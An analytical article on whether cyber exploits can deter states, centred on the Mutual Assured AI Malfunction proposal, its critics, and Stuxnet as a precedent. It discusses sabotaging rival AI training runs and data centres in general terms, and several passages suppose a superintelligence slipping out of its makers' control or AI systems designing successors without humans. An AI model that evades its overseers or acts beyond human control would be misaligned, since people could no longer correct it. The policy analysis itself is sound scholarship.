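# Cyber exploits as instruments of deterrence between states

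## What are cyber exploits, and when does a threat deter?

A cyber exploit is code or a technique that uses a flaw in software or hardware to make a computer do something its owner did not intend. Criminals use exploits to steal, and intelligence services use them to spy. States can also use them to damage things a rival's computers control, such as power grids and weapons. Since 2025, there has also been debate about using them against the data centres that train artificial intelligence. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose by it. Whether exploits can deter depends on what it takes to do damage with one and to make a rival heed a threat.

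### From flaw to weapon

Specialists call the flaw a vulnerability. Most vulnerabilities are mistakes in design or programming, though a state may also bribe or persuade a supplier to build one in. According to the National Academies' 2009 chapter *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, every successful cyberattack requires a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload. In the chapter's example of a filing cabinet, the vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick. Access is a way of getting to the cabinet, which is simple in a Washington office and very hard on the International Space Station. The payload is what the intruder does once the drawer is open, such as destroying or altering the papers.

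Espionage and sabotage can exploit the same vulnerability and use the same route into a network. Only the payload, the code that runs once the intruder is inside, differs, so a state that finds an intruder in its network often cannot tell whether the intruder came to copy files or to wreck the machines. The ambiguity is greatest with pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a rival's systems in peacetime in order to disrupt them later if needed.

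Once the maker of a product learns of a vulnerability, it can issue a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the maker does not know of it, or an exploit that uses such a vulnerability. The name refers to the number of days the defender has had to prepare. Patches take time to spread, partly because administrators sometimes delay a fix that could stop an application their organisation depends on, and attackers use that time to target unpatched systems. Not every operation requires a zero-day. Max Smeets, who wrote a book on why states struggle to build military cyber forces, argues in War on the Rocks that known exploits can be highly effective when the attacker has superior knowledge of the target.

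An exploit alone is not yet a weapon. The Atlantic Council's *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (2021) divides offensive capability into five pillars, one of which covers both finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The other four are building the payload, controlling it once it is inside the target, managing the operation, and providing training and support. Smeets puts people first on a similar list, including linguists, analysts and lawyers as well as programmers.

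Access is often the hardest part. Unskilled attackers frequently deface public websites because these are on the internet and run common software. A fighter aircraft's electronics are not online and use specialized software. The National Academies' chapter suggests that to attack them, a state would probably have to obtain a secret copy of the software to study and then get close to the aircraft or its supply chain. Access may also be temporary, as when a submarine's office network is connected to the internet in port but completely cut off at sea. According to the chapter, a rival's most sensitive systems are likely to be difficult targets in general, although rivals also cut costs and make careless mistakes that attackers can't count on.

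Attackers also need knowledge of the particular target. According to an article from the Marine Corps Association, each target is unique in its configuration, software and administrators' habits, so each needs a tailored solution. ALSSA, a US military doctrine centre, gives the example of an attack on one person's phone. The operators must know the exact make and model and then find a way in, and a careful target who changes phones often adds to their work each time.

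Exploits are harder to maintain than missiles. A missile ages slowly, and its owner can inspect it. An exploit can stop working because the rival replaced a server, changed a setting or installed a patch meant to stop someone else's attack, and the state that holds the exploit may not find out until it tries to use it. Compared with conventional weapons, cyberattack costs more in research than in procurement, usually requires more intelligence and involves more uncertainty in planning, according to the National Academies' chapter. Some of its tools work only once or a few times. These are reasons to be cautious about the common belief that the attacker has the advantage in cyberspace. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) reviewed the literature and found that scholars lean towards that belief but have not reached a consensus.

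### What it means to deter

Deterring someone means keeping them from an act they might want to commit, while compelling them means making them do something they would rather not do. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, notes that the economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of nuclear strategy, coined the word "compellence" for the second. "Do not attack our laboratory" is a deterrent demand, and "close your laboratory" is a compellent one. Strategists usually expect compellence to be harder because the target has to visibly give something up. But the distinction can blur, and Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, regards it as a matter of wording, because one can describe any compellent threat as deterring a rival from continuing on its present course.

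Deterrence works in two ways. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed; in computing, this means hardened systems, isolated networks and the ability to recover quickly. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards, whether or not the act succeeded. The RAND study *What Deters and Why* (2018) reports a classic argument for preferring denial: an attacker can see defences, but must guess the defender's intentions to estimate the likely punishment. Most states combine the two.

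A threat of punishment has to be credible, which means the rival believes that the threatener can and would carry it out. Because deterrence depends on this belief, it can fail even when there is powerful evidence of the risks. *What Deters and Why* cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as a leading case.

Punishment also requires attribution, which means finding out who carried out the cyberattack. This can be hard because skilled attackers can route an operation through other people's machines in several countries. Blagden thinks strategists have exaggerated the problem, because a victim can supplement technical tracing by asking whose interests the attack served. When Iran discovered in 2010 that the malware later named Stuxnet had attacked its nuclear facilities, it had good reason to suspect Israel, the United States or one of their allies without any advanced forensics. Blagden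 adds that a victim can retaliate against an interest that all the suspects share, even without knowing which of them was guilty. This argument is strong only when few states had a motive. Blagden concedes that such retaliation may hit the innocent and that a third state could stage an attack to frame someone else.

### The basic condition

These ideas fit into one inequality. A threat of punishment deters an attack when

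*p* × *C* > *G*

where *G* is what the attacker expects to gain, *C* is the cost that effective retaliation would impose on it, and *p* is the chance, in the attacker's own estimation, that such retaliation will come.

Suppose the gain from an attack is 10 and the cost of retaliation is 50. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at 30%, the expected cost is 15, which exceeds the gain, so the attacker holds back. At 15%, the expected cost is only 7.5, so the attack goes ahead. The threshold is *G* divided by *C*, here 20%. The units are arbitrary, and no government has a scale for measuring these quantities, but the inequality shows which ones matter and how a change in one can offset a change in another.

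Denial works by lowering *G*, the attacker's expected gain. An expected gain of 10 might come from a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 20. If better defences cut the chance of success to 25%, the expected gain falls to 5, and the 15% chance of retaliation that previously failed to deter the attack is now enough. A state that cannot make its threats more believable can still deter by making its systems harder to damage.

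The inequality also leaves out what the attacker might lose by holding back. *What Deters and Why* stresses that leaders compare an act with its alternatives. Soviet leaders invaded Afghanistan in 1979 largely because they feared what would follow if they let a client state leave the communist camp. If the attacker in the example expected to lose 10 by doing nothing, the expected loss from retaliation would have to exceed 20, and the threshold would rise from 20% to 40%. A government is therefore harder to deter when it believes its rival is about to gain a lasting advantage.

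Three things lower *p* in cyberspace. The victim may fail to identify the attacker, or may not be sure enough to act. The exploits it saved for retaliation may no longer work because the attacker has patched the flaws or closed off the access. And the attacker may not believe the threat, because it has never seen the capability or doubts the victim's will to use it. If the attacker gives the victim a two-thirds chance of overcoming each problem, and the problems are independent, the chance of overcoming all three is about 30%. If each chance falls to 53%, the combined chance falls to 15%, so a modest loss of confidence at every step can be enough to make a threat fail to deter.

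Patching matters less if the victim can retaliate by other means. Blagden answers the claim that secret cyber weapons cannot deter by pointing out that a state may respond to a cyberattack with sanctions, conventional force or, at the extreme, nuclear weapons. But an attacker will rightly doubt that any state would start a war over a modest disruption.

### The nuclear comparison

Nearly all of this vocabulary comes from the Cold War and is modelled on mutual assured destruction. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as US Secretary of Defense, defined assured destruction as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an aggressor "even after absorbing a surprise first strike". The capability had to be real, and the other side had to believe both in it and in the will to use it. By McNamara's count, US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, of which 400 would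 have killed over a third of the Soviet population and destroyed half of Soviet industry. When both sides hold such a force, each can badly harm the other and neither can prevent it, a condition called mutual vulnerability. *C* is then so large that *p* can be tiny. If the attacker stands to gain 10, a cost of 10,000 deters at any probability above one in a thousand. A cyberattack threatens far less harm, so it deters only if it is far more likely to be carried out. A state that shows an exploit may also lose the use of it, whereas the nuclear powers could display their missiles and still use them.

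Mutual vulnerability does not by itself make a crisis safe. In the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), Schelling recalls how American strategists came to see that an enemy might be tempted to launch a surprise attack if it thought it could destroy the other side's forces before they left the ground, especially if it feared that those forces were about to strike. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when war seems possible. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* treats it as half of strategic stability, the other half being that neither side has an incentive to build more nuclear arms.

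Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, explains why even the certainty of retaliation may fail to keep the peace. If striking first brings some advantage and war looks likely enough anyway, a pre-emptive strike can seem the least bad choice, even to a state that knows it will suffer terribly. Powell also examines games that stay completely stable despite such an advantage, so the danger depends on circumstances. Blagden describes how cyberspace could create this danger. Each side knows that the other would like to disable its command systems at the outset, so each may feel pressure to act first.

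Historians dispute how much the nuclear model explains even about nuclear weapons. Gavin points out that strategists never agreed on a definition of strategic stability, and that the historical record offers little support for the fears of accidental war and surprise attack behind the concept. Schelling himself argued for stability in print, but in 1961 he advised President Kennedy to plan for nuclear strikes as bargaining signals.

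### Two different threats

*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) points out that "cyber deterrence" can mean either threatening a cyberattack to deter any kind of act or threatening any kind of punishment to deter a cyberattack.

Booth and Reddie tested both with a wargame called Tantalus. Three players lead imaginary countries, trying to develop them while fending one another off, according to Sandia Lab News (2024), the newsletter of the US laboratory where Booth works. In each round, players choose an action, hear one another's threats, and can then change their choice before it takes effect. This lets the researchers observe threats succeeding, which the historical record almost never shows. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, cyber threats changed fewer plans than nuclear threats. However, players planning a cyberattack backed down under threat about as readily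 as those planning a conventional attack. Players also made threats against cyberattacks much less often, as if they thought such attacks were inevitable. Because players risk nothing real, the comparisons between kinds of threat are more trustworthy than any absolute success rate.

The debate on AI has the same division. A state may threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects to stop a bid for dominance, which is the core of the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Or it may threaten to retaliate, by whatever means, against anyone who sabotages its own projects. The threat of sabotage relies on denial as much as on punishment, because a successful attack would itself thwart the bid. It comes close to compellence when the rival's project is already running. The threat of retaliation is ordinary deterrence by punishment.

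A state's threat to sabotage a rival becomes less credible as the rival's threat to retaliate becomes more credible. Suppose a state would gain 10 by sabotaging its rival's AI project and lose 50 if the rival struck back. If it thinks the chance of retaliation is 30%, its expected loss is 15, so it leaves the project alone, and the rival has no reason to take its warnings of sabotage seriously. If it thinks the chance is 15%, its expected loss is only 7.5, so it attacks, and the rival does have reason to take the warnings seriously.

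## How is the threat of sabotage meant to deter a bid for AI dominance?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage any project that is about to give a rival overwhelming superiority in AI, and that a state which expects such sabotage will not make the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Sabotage risks retaliation, so the threat is believable only if leaving the project alone would be even worse for the state making the threat, as the paper argues it would be.

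The state in the earlier example would gain 10 by sabotaging its rival's project and lose 50 if the rival struck back. If it also expects to lose 100 by doing nothing, attacking is the better choice even if retaliation is certain, because a net loss of 40 is smaller than a loss of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that an AI race could put governments in this position.

### Why rivals would attack

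Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one state's superintelligence would endanger every other state, whether or not its makers kept control of it. Makers who kept control could use it to develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps to disable a rival's nuclear forces. If they lost control, the AI itself would threaten everyone, including their allies.

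A small lead would not frighten rivals this much. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and could very probably steal American models if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the gap could quickly widen through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

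A formal model helps to explain why the state that is behind might not feel safe waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the cost of attacking. With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, a strike that has a 90% chance of success needs a prize of about 122. At a 10% chance, the prize has to exceed 9,100. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack therefore make waiting the safer course. In the paper's model of the AI race, the loser has nothing comparable. The winner dominates it completely, and if the winner loses control of its AI, the loser shares in the ruin.

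That conclusion depends on the assumption of complete dominance, which many analysts doubt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attack would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

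Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it quite unclear whether AI could give any state a decisive advantage, but they warn that a state might still start a preventive war if it believed a rival could gain one. Doubts about superintelligence therefore undermine MAIM only if governments share them. At present, governments do not seem alarmed enough for MAIM to work. Michael Mazarr, a deterrence specialist at the think tank RAND, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on official thinking in China describe a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He also expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would offer total dominance.

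MAIM also requires AI projects to be easier to attack than to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that training the most advanced systems takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company in a race would rather spend on research. Wildeford and Delaney reply that the owner of a damaged data centre can rebuild it or move the work elsewhere, and that future projects may spread their training over many sites. The premise is stronger for today's concentrated projects than for future ones.

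If both premises hold, the threat of sabotage makes a bid for dominance a poor investment, which is known as deterrence by denial. Suppose success would be worth 100, and the project costs 10 and has a 50% chance of succeeding. The expected profit is 40. If sabotage would defeat four out of five otherwise successful projects, the chance of success falls to 10% and the expected profit to zero. But if sabotage would defeat only half of them, the expected profit is still 15, and a government that cared only about expected profit would go ahead.

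Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both a prediction and a policy. They say the mutual threat of sabotage is already the default, and they want states to make it more stable. The prediction could be right even if the policy is bad, since states might sabotage one another's projects and end up at war.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival is building and where it is vulnerable. It could then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to spoil the training of an AI so that it performs worse than its makers hoped. Overt cyberattacks come next, for example on the systems that power or cool a data centre. If these fail, the state might consider physical ("kinetic") strikes with missiles or other weapons. Finally, it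 could resort to broader hostilities and threaten things unrelated to AI.

Escalating step by step gives the rival a chance to back down, and it suits an attacker who does not know how much force will be needed. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes both points. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours an international halt to advanced AI development.

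Cyber exploits matter most in the middle of the escalation ladder, between spying and bombing. A state that can only spy on a rival's AI project or bomb it has to choose between accepting the rival's dominance and starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to develop more ways of disabling AI projects by cyberattack, so that they need not resort to missiles. Cyberattacks would also break less with custom. Delaney notes that states already treat them as normal, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside the accepted rules.

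However, having more cyber options does not give states a clear escalation ladder. Since espionage and preparation for sabotage look alike, the victim may think that the attacker has escalated further than it has. With covert sabotage, the victim may instead miss the warning, because if the attack works as intended, it may blame its own engineers for a disappointing model. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states should use escalating attacks to communicate "rising discomfort" with a project, but this requires the victim to know that it was attacked and have a fair idea of who did it and why. A state can explain this in a private message, but it then gives up deniability and probably the access it used.

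### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name MAIM imitates MAD (mutual assured destruction). Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, but under MAIM it threatens to attack first, while its rival is still pursuing AI dominance. Mazarr regards this as the reverse of the nuclear logic, because MAD kept the peace by making a first strike pointless for either side.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear retaliation so likely. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will probably survive the attack and reach their targets. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. Wildeford and Delaney find each of these features missing or in doubt for AI.

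Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. They are right about attribution where deterrence by denial is concerned. A government that expects someone to wreck its project has reason not to start, even if it will never find out who did it. But if MAIM does not work like MAD, the decades without nuclear war are no evidence that it will succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer the precedent of the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, which is not encouraging. The Stuxnet attack did not deter Iran from continuing to enrich uranium. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States, China and Russia all do.

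### Would the threat change a rival's plans?

In a 2025 critique, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller observed that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage. The state therefore has little more to lose by trying. MIRI also doubts that the threat would work, because it expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, and it doubts that the prospect of delay would deter a government that believed its survival was at stake. Deterring such a government would require a threat of wider punishment, which brings a much greater risk of war.

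Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis as members of rival governments. In two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams have commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both sides then carried on at a slower pace. Abecassis had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or physical strikes halted AI development. The sample is small, as Abecassis admits, and the result partly depends on how effective the organisers assume sabotage is.

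Hendrycks and Khoja argue that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If rivals tie their threats to the most dangerous methods, it may choose safer ones. If it ignores every warning, its rivals will at least know what kind of state they are dealing with. Hendrycks and Khoja add that, in practice, they do not believe any state would continue if it expected such a response.

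This is a good case for sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it is weaker than the original claim that no state would dare to bid for dominance. The last part of the reply assumes what the critics dispute. A government that expects to lose 100 if its rival achieves dominance first will not abandon its own project because of a threat that might make it lose 10. It would want to know that its rival was stopping too, and it cannot learn that from sabotage alone.

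### Red lines

For a threat to work, the other side has to know what will trigger it. A nuclear launch is a single event, but AI improves a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami and argue that if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence, no single step gives China an obvious reason to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion," in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They say sabotage would clearly be warranted if a rival state were running one. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could wait to act, and some researchers think a recursion could run too fast for outsiders to identify it and respond. Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to start a recursion, does not help much. An AI that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research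 too, so a state that tried to forbid advances in research ability would end up forbidding advances in programming as well.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid.

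Ambiguity does work in some cases, and any critics who thought that deterrence always needs an exact threshold were wrong. But the power grid is an easier case, because everyone would notice if it went down and the attacker would know that it had caused the outage. The start of self-reinforcing AI progress might not be clear even to the laboratory concerned. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that its early stages have arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. No state has treated this as crossing a red line, and it is hard to see which further increase in the share of work done by AI would justify an attack.

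MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can watch these more easily, and a saboteur would have more time to act. But such a line would also prevent much AI development that threatens nobody.

### Seeing a rival's progress

A clear line is of little use if states cannot tell when a rival has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold considers this the most serious weakness of MAIM. He argues that chips and data centres are visible but may be poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can achieve the same result with less hardware. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost far less than its American counterparts. Rapid progress would leave less time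 to notice such advances, and any intelligence service would struggle to monitor dozens of research sites.

Both false alarms and missed breakthroughs would be dangerous. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakes this for a race to superintelligence, and attacks. If it missed a real breakthrough, it would face a dominant rival. Fear of missing one could set off a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. The two sides would also differ in how well they could monitor each other. Arnold thinks that Western laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, although Chinese firms reveal a good deal by publishing their models.

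Cyber operations can make it harder for states to judge their relative strength. Rendall and colleagues write that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the danger to AI races in general. States would spy on one another and worry about breakthroughs even if no one had proposed MAIM. In their view, MAIM adds remedies, including talks about red lines and verification. This answers Arnold only in part. The uncertainty would exist anyway, but a government committed to attacking projects it considers dangerous will do more harm when it misjudges one than a government without that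 commitment.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a natural path towards cooperation, with espionage coming first and agreed verification later. This could solve the problem if spies learned enough to tell states when to act on their early threats. That is plausible while laboratories remain easy to penetrate, but less so once they tighten their security.

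### The will to attack

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would carry out the threat. Unlike launching missiles at a data centre, training an AI is a normal and legitimate activity. A Chinese leader would have to be very sure that AI was about to bring American domination, and prefer the risk of nuclear war to that outcome. An American leader might also mistake a sincere Chinese warning for a bluff.

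Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is already the job of intelligence agencies, which need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, and of military cyber units, which need as little to prepare attacks on them. They also expect opinion to change as governments come to understand the stakes, as it did on mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The reply makes a persuasive case that states are already looking for ways into one another's AI projects. But carrying out an attack is a political decision, and the reply gives little reason to think that leaders would make it before opinion had changed. Threats are most credible at the bottom of the escalation ladder, where attacks are quiet, familiar and least damaging. Threats of strikes that might end a project are much less credible.

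Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguous red lines by citing a nuclear warning that also counts against their case for deterrence by sabotage. The 2018 American nuclear posture review, which Wildeford and Delaney cite, said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. If this warning has protected the power grid, it may also protect data centres from sabotage.

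Mazarr restates two further objections from the RAND critique. The first is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. The second is that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack, which puts pressure on its rivals to attack early. Since nobody would know when the critical moment had arrived, Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The pressure to attack early is harder to dismiss than the number of targets, which matters less if the most advanced training happens at a few large sites, as Delaney suggests when describing computing power as very centralized.

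Hendrycks and Khoja again say that the critics are blaming MAIM for the dangers of the race itself, and they argue that MAIM's escalation ladder, with clearer communication and milder first steps, would make premature attacks less likely than they are now. This is surely true for two governments that have already decided to sabotage each other, but it does not show that governments which have not yet decided to do so should adopt the doctrine.

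Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it does, he puts the chance that China will attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months at 60%. If that happens, he sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these figures gives about a 25% chance that all three will happen. The figures are one analyst's judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

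### What a stable regime would need

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a scenario they call "Threat of Sabotage", in which countries keep their AI development slow because they fear one another's attacks. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at MIRI and would prefer an agreed halt. They think the stability of the scenario depends mainly on how well states can see one another's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long a state would need to break out, meaning to advance secretly beyond the level that its rivals tolerate. The basic requirement is a race against time:

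time to detect + time to sabotage < breakout time

If rivals need three months to notice a forbidden project and two more to disable it, they can stop a project that takes a year but not one that takes four months. Once a state has AI systems that can do AI research, its breakout time may be very short even with limited computing power. Barnett and Scher therefore suggest that countries might have to dismantle data centres or delete their most capable systems. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the signatories destroyed existing ships, but concede that it would be difficult to verify that a country had deleted an AI.

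A laboratory's security must be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing an AI, but weak enough for rival states to see what is going on and interfere. Intelligence services have more skill, money and patience than criminals, so such a level of security may exist, but keeping to it would be difficult. Each laboratory would have to stop improving its defences at a point it could not measure exactly, and trust that the states able to get in would not simply steal the model. Theft could even take the place of sabotage, since a state that can copy its rival's AI has less reason to fear falling behind. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of either stealing the best models or disrupting them.

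States may also run out of ways to sabotage AI projects. Barnett and Scher ask whether attacks would remain possible if each one used up a method and prompted the victim to strengthen its defences. An exploit that works only once can delay one project, but a lasting deterrence regime needs a steady supply of new exploits.

Even under a stable regime, countries that trusted one another not to seek dominance might rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high and the risk of losing control as medium.

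### Alternatives proposed in 2026

Several researchers have since looked for ways to give rivals less to fear and so less reason to attack. Patell and Guest propose that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. It could make public commitments that would be embarrassing to break, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI systems. But a state that gained overwhelming power might no longer care about the penalty for breaking its word, and its leaders or their intentions might change.

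Patell and Guest think that uncertainty makes sabotage easier to prevent. A rival might doubt that decisive superiority is possible, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that the United States would use it to destroy others. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, its expected loss from doing nothing falls from 100 to 12.5. In the earlier example, a chance of retaliation above 45% is then enough to prevent sabotage, whereas before even certain retaliation was not. Reassurance can therefore help even if it doesn't completely convince the rival.

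Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The promise alone would not be enough, so his plan also includes better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling behind, and above all resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, along with the means to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

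These plans conflict with MAIM in practice. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and protecting AI facilities so that nobody could expect to cripple them in one attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and warn that rivals could see attempts to protect them as a drastic escalation. A hidden and well-defended project would terrify everyone else if the leap to superintelligence is as sudden as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but the same precautions would remove much of the temptation to attack if progress is as gradual and uneven as Mazarr expects.

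## How far could a cyberattack set back an AI project?

The strength of a sabotage threat depends on how long the damage would last. A government will probably continue with an AI project if it expects sabotage to delay it by three weeks, but may reconsider if it expects a delay of three years. There is little public evidence about how long sabotage would delay an AI project. The closest substitutes are the history of Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and a model of what physical strikes on data centres would achieve.

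### What an attacker could damage

Public figures for how quickly AI projects recover from sabotage are lacking, but the way the projects work gives a rough idea.

In a training run, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers that make up a model. Developers save copies along the way, so if an attack crashes the run, they lose the work done since the last copy and the time it takes to repair the system. An attack that quietly corrupts the run could set the project back much further. If the developers do not notice the corruption for six weeks, they may have to discard six weeks of work, then spend more time finding the fault and deciding which earlier copies they can trust.

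A finished model is a set of files, so a developer with a backup that the attacker cannot reach can restore it in hours or days. Without a backup, the developer would have to train the model again, which could take months, though its staff would still know how to do it.

Attacks on power and cooling stop a data centre quickly, but the stoppage may be short. In December 2015, hackers disabled the control systems of Ukraine's power grid and left large parts of the country without electricity for several hours (Aanonsen, 2025, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*). A data centre could restart soon after such an interruption. But if an attack wrecked large transformers or cooling machinery, repairs could take many months, because manufacturers build much of this equipment to order.

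Chip supply would probably take the longest to recover. Only a handful of factories make and package the most advanced chips, and rebuilding one takes years. But a cyberattack that halts a factory without ruining its machines would interrupt supply for much less time, and chips already installed in data centres would keep working.

The damage that hackers can cause most easily is usually also the quickest to repair. Hidden corruption is the main exception, and Stuxnet is the best-documented attempt to use it against a strategic programme.

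### How Stuxnet worked

Iran enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed in thousands of tall cylinders called centrifuges. The Natanz plant used the IR-1, an obsolete European design that Iran got through the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan. These centrifuges broke often. Iran accepted the failures because it could make centrifuges faster than they broke, according to *To kill a centrifuge* (2013), an analysis of the malware by Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems.

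By the mid-2000s, diplomacy and sanctions had failed to stop Iran's uranium enrichment. According to *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025), President George W. Bush wanted an option between air strikes and doing nothing. The result was a sabotage campaign code-named Olympic Games, which most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel. President Obama accelerated it, partly because he feared that Israel would otherwise bomb Iran and start a regional war.

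The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the Stuxnet malware had to travel on a portable device, perhaps one an employee carried in unknowingly. An early version was apparently active by late 2007. It interfered with valves in six of the 18 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, in one part of the plant. This could have damaged many machines without destroying so many that the operators became suspicious, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). A 2009 version changed the speed of the centrifuges instead, and it could also spread by itself using four zero-days. The operators' instruments gave no sign of what was wrong.

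Langner calls Stuxnet a low-yield weapon. The attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but they chose to shorten the machines' lives and let the Iranians blame themselves. "The idea was to string it out as long as possible," one participant told reporters, as quoted by Vićić and colleagues. Sudden destruction would have given the operation away, and Langner doubts it would have gained more time. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in reserve, and Pakistan still built a bomb after losing 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981.

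### How much damage it did

Stuxnet is usually estimated to have disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The estimate comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which drew on quarterly reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit the plant. The paper concluded that Iran had removed and replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010, over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Officials close to the IAEA told the researchers that up to 10% of centrifuges could normally fail in a year. At that rate, a plant of this size would lose about 220 in three months, so normal failures don't explain the number replaced.

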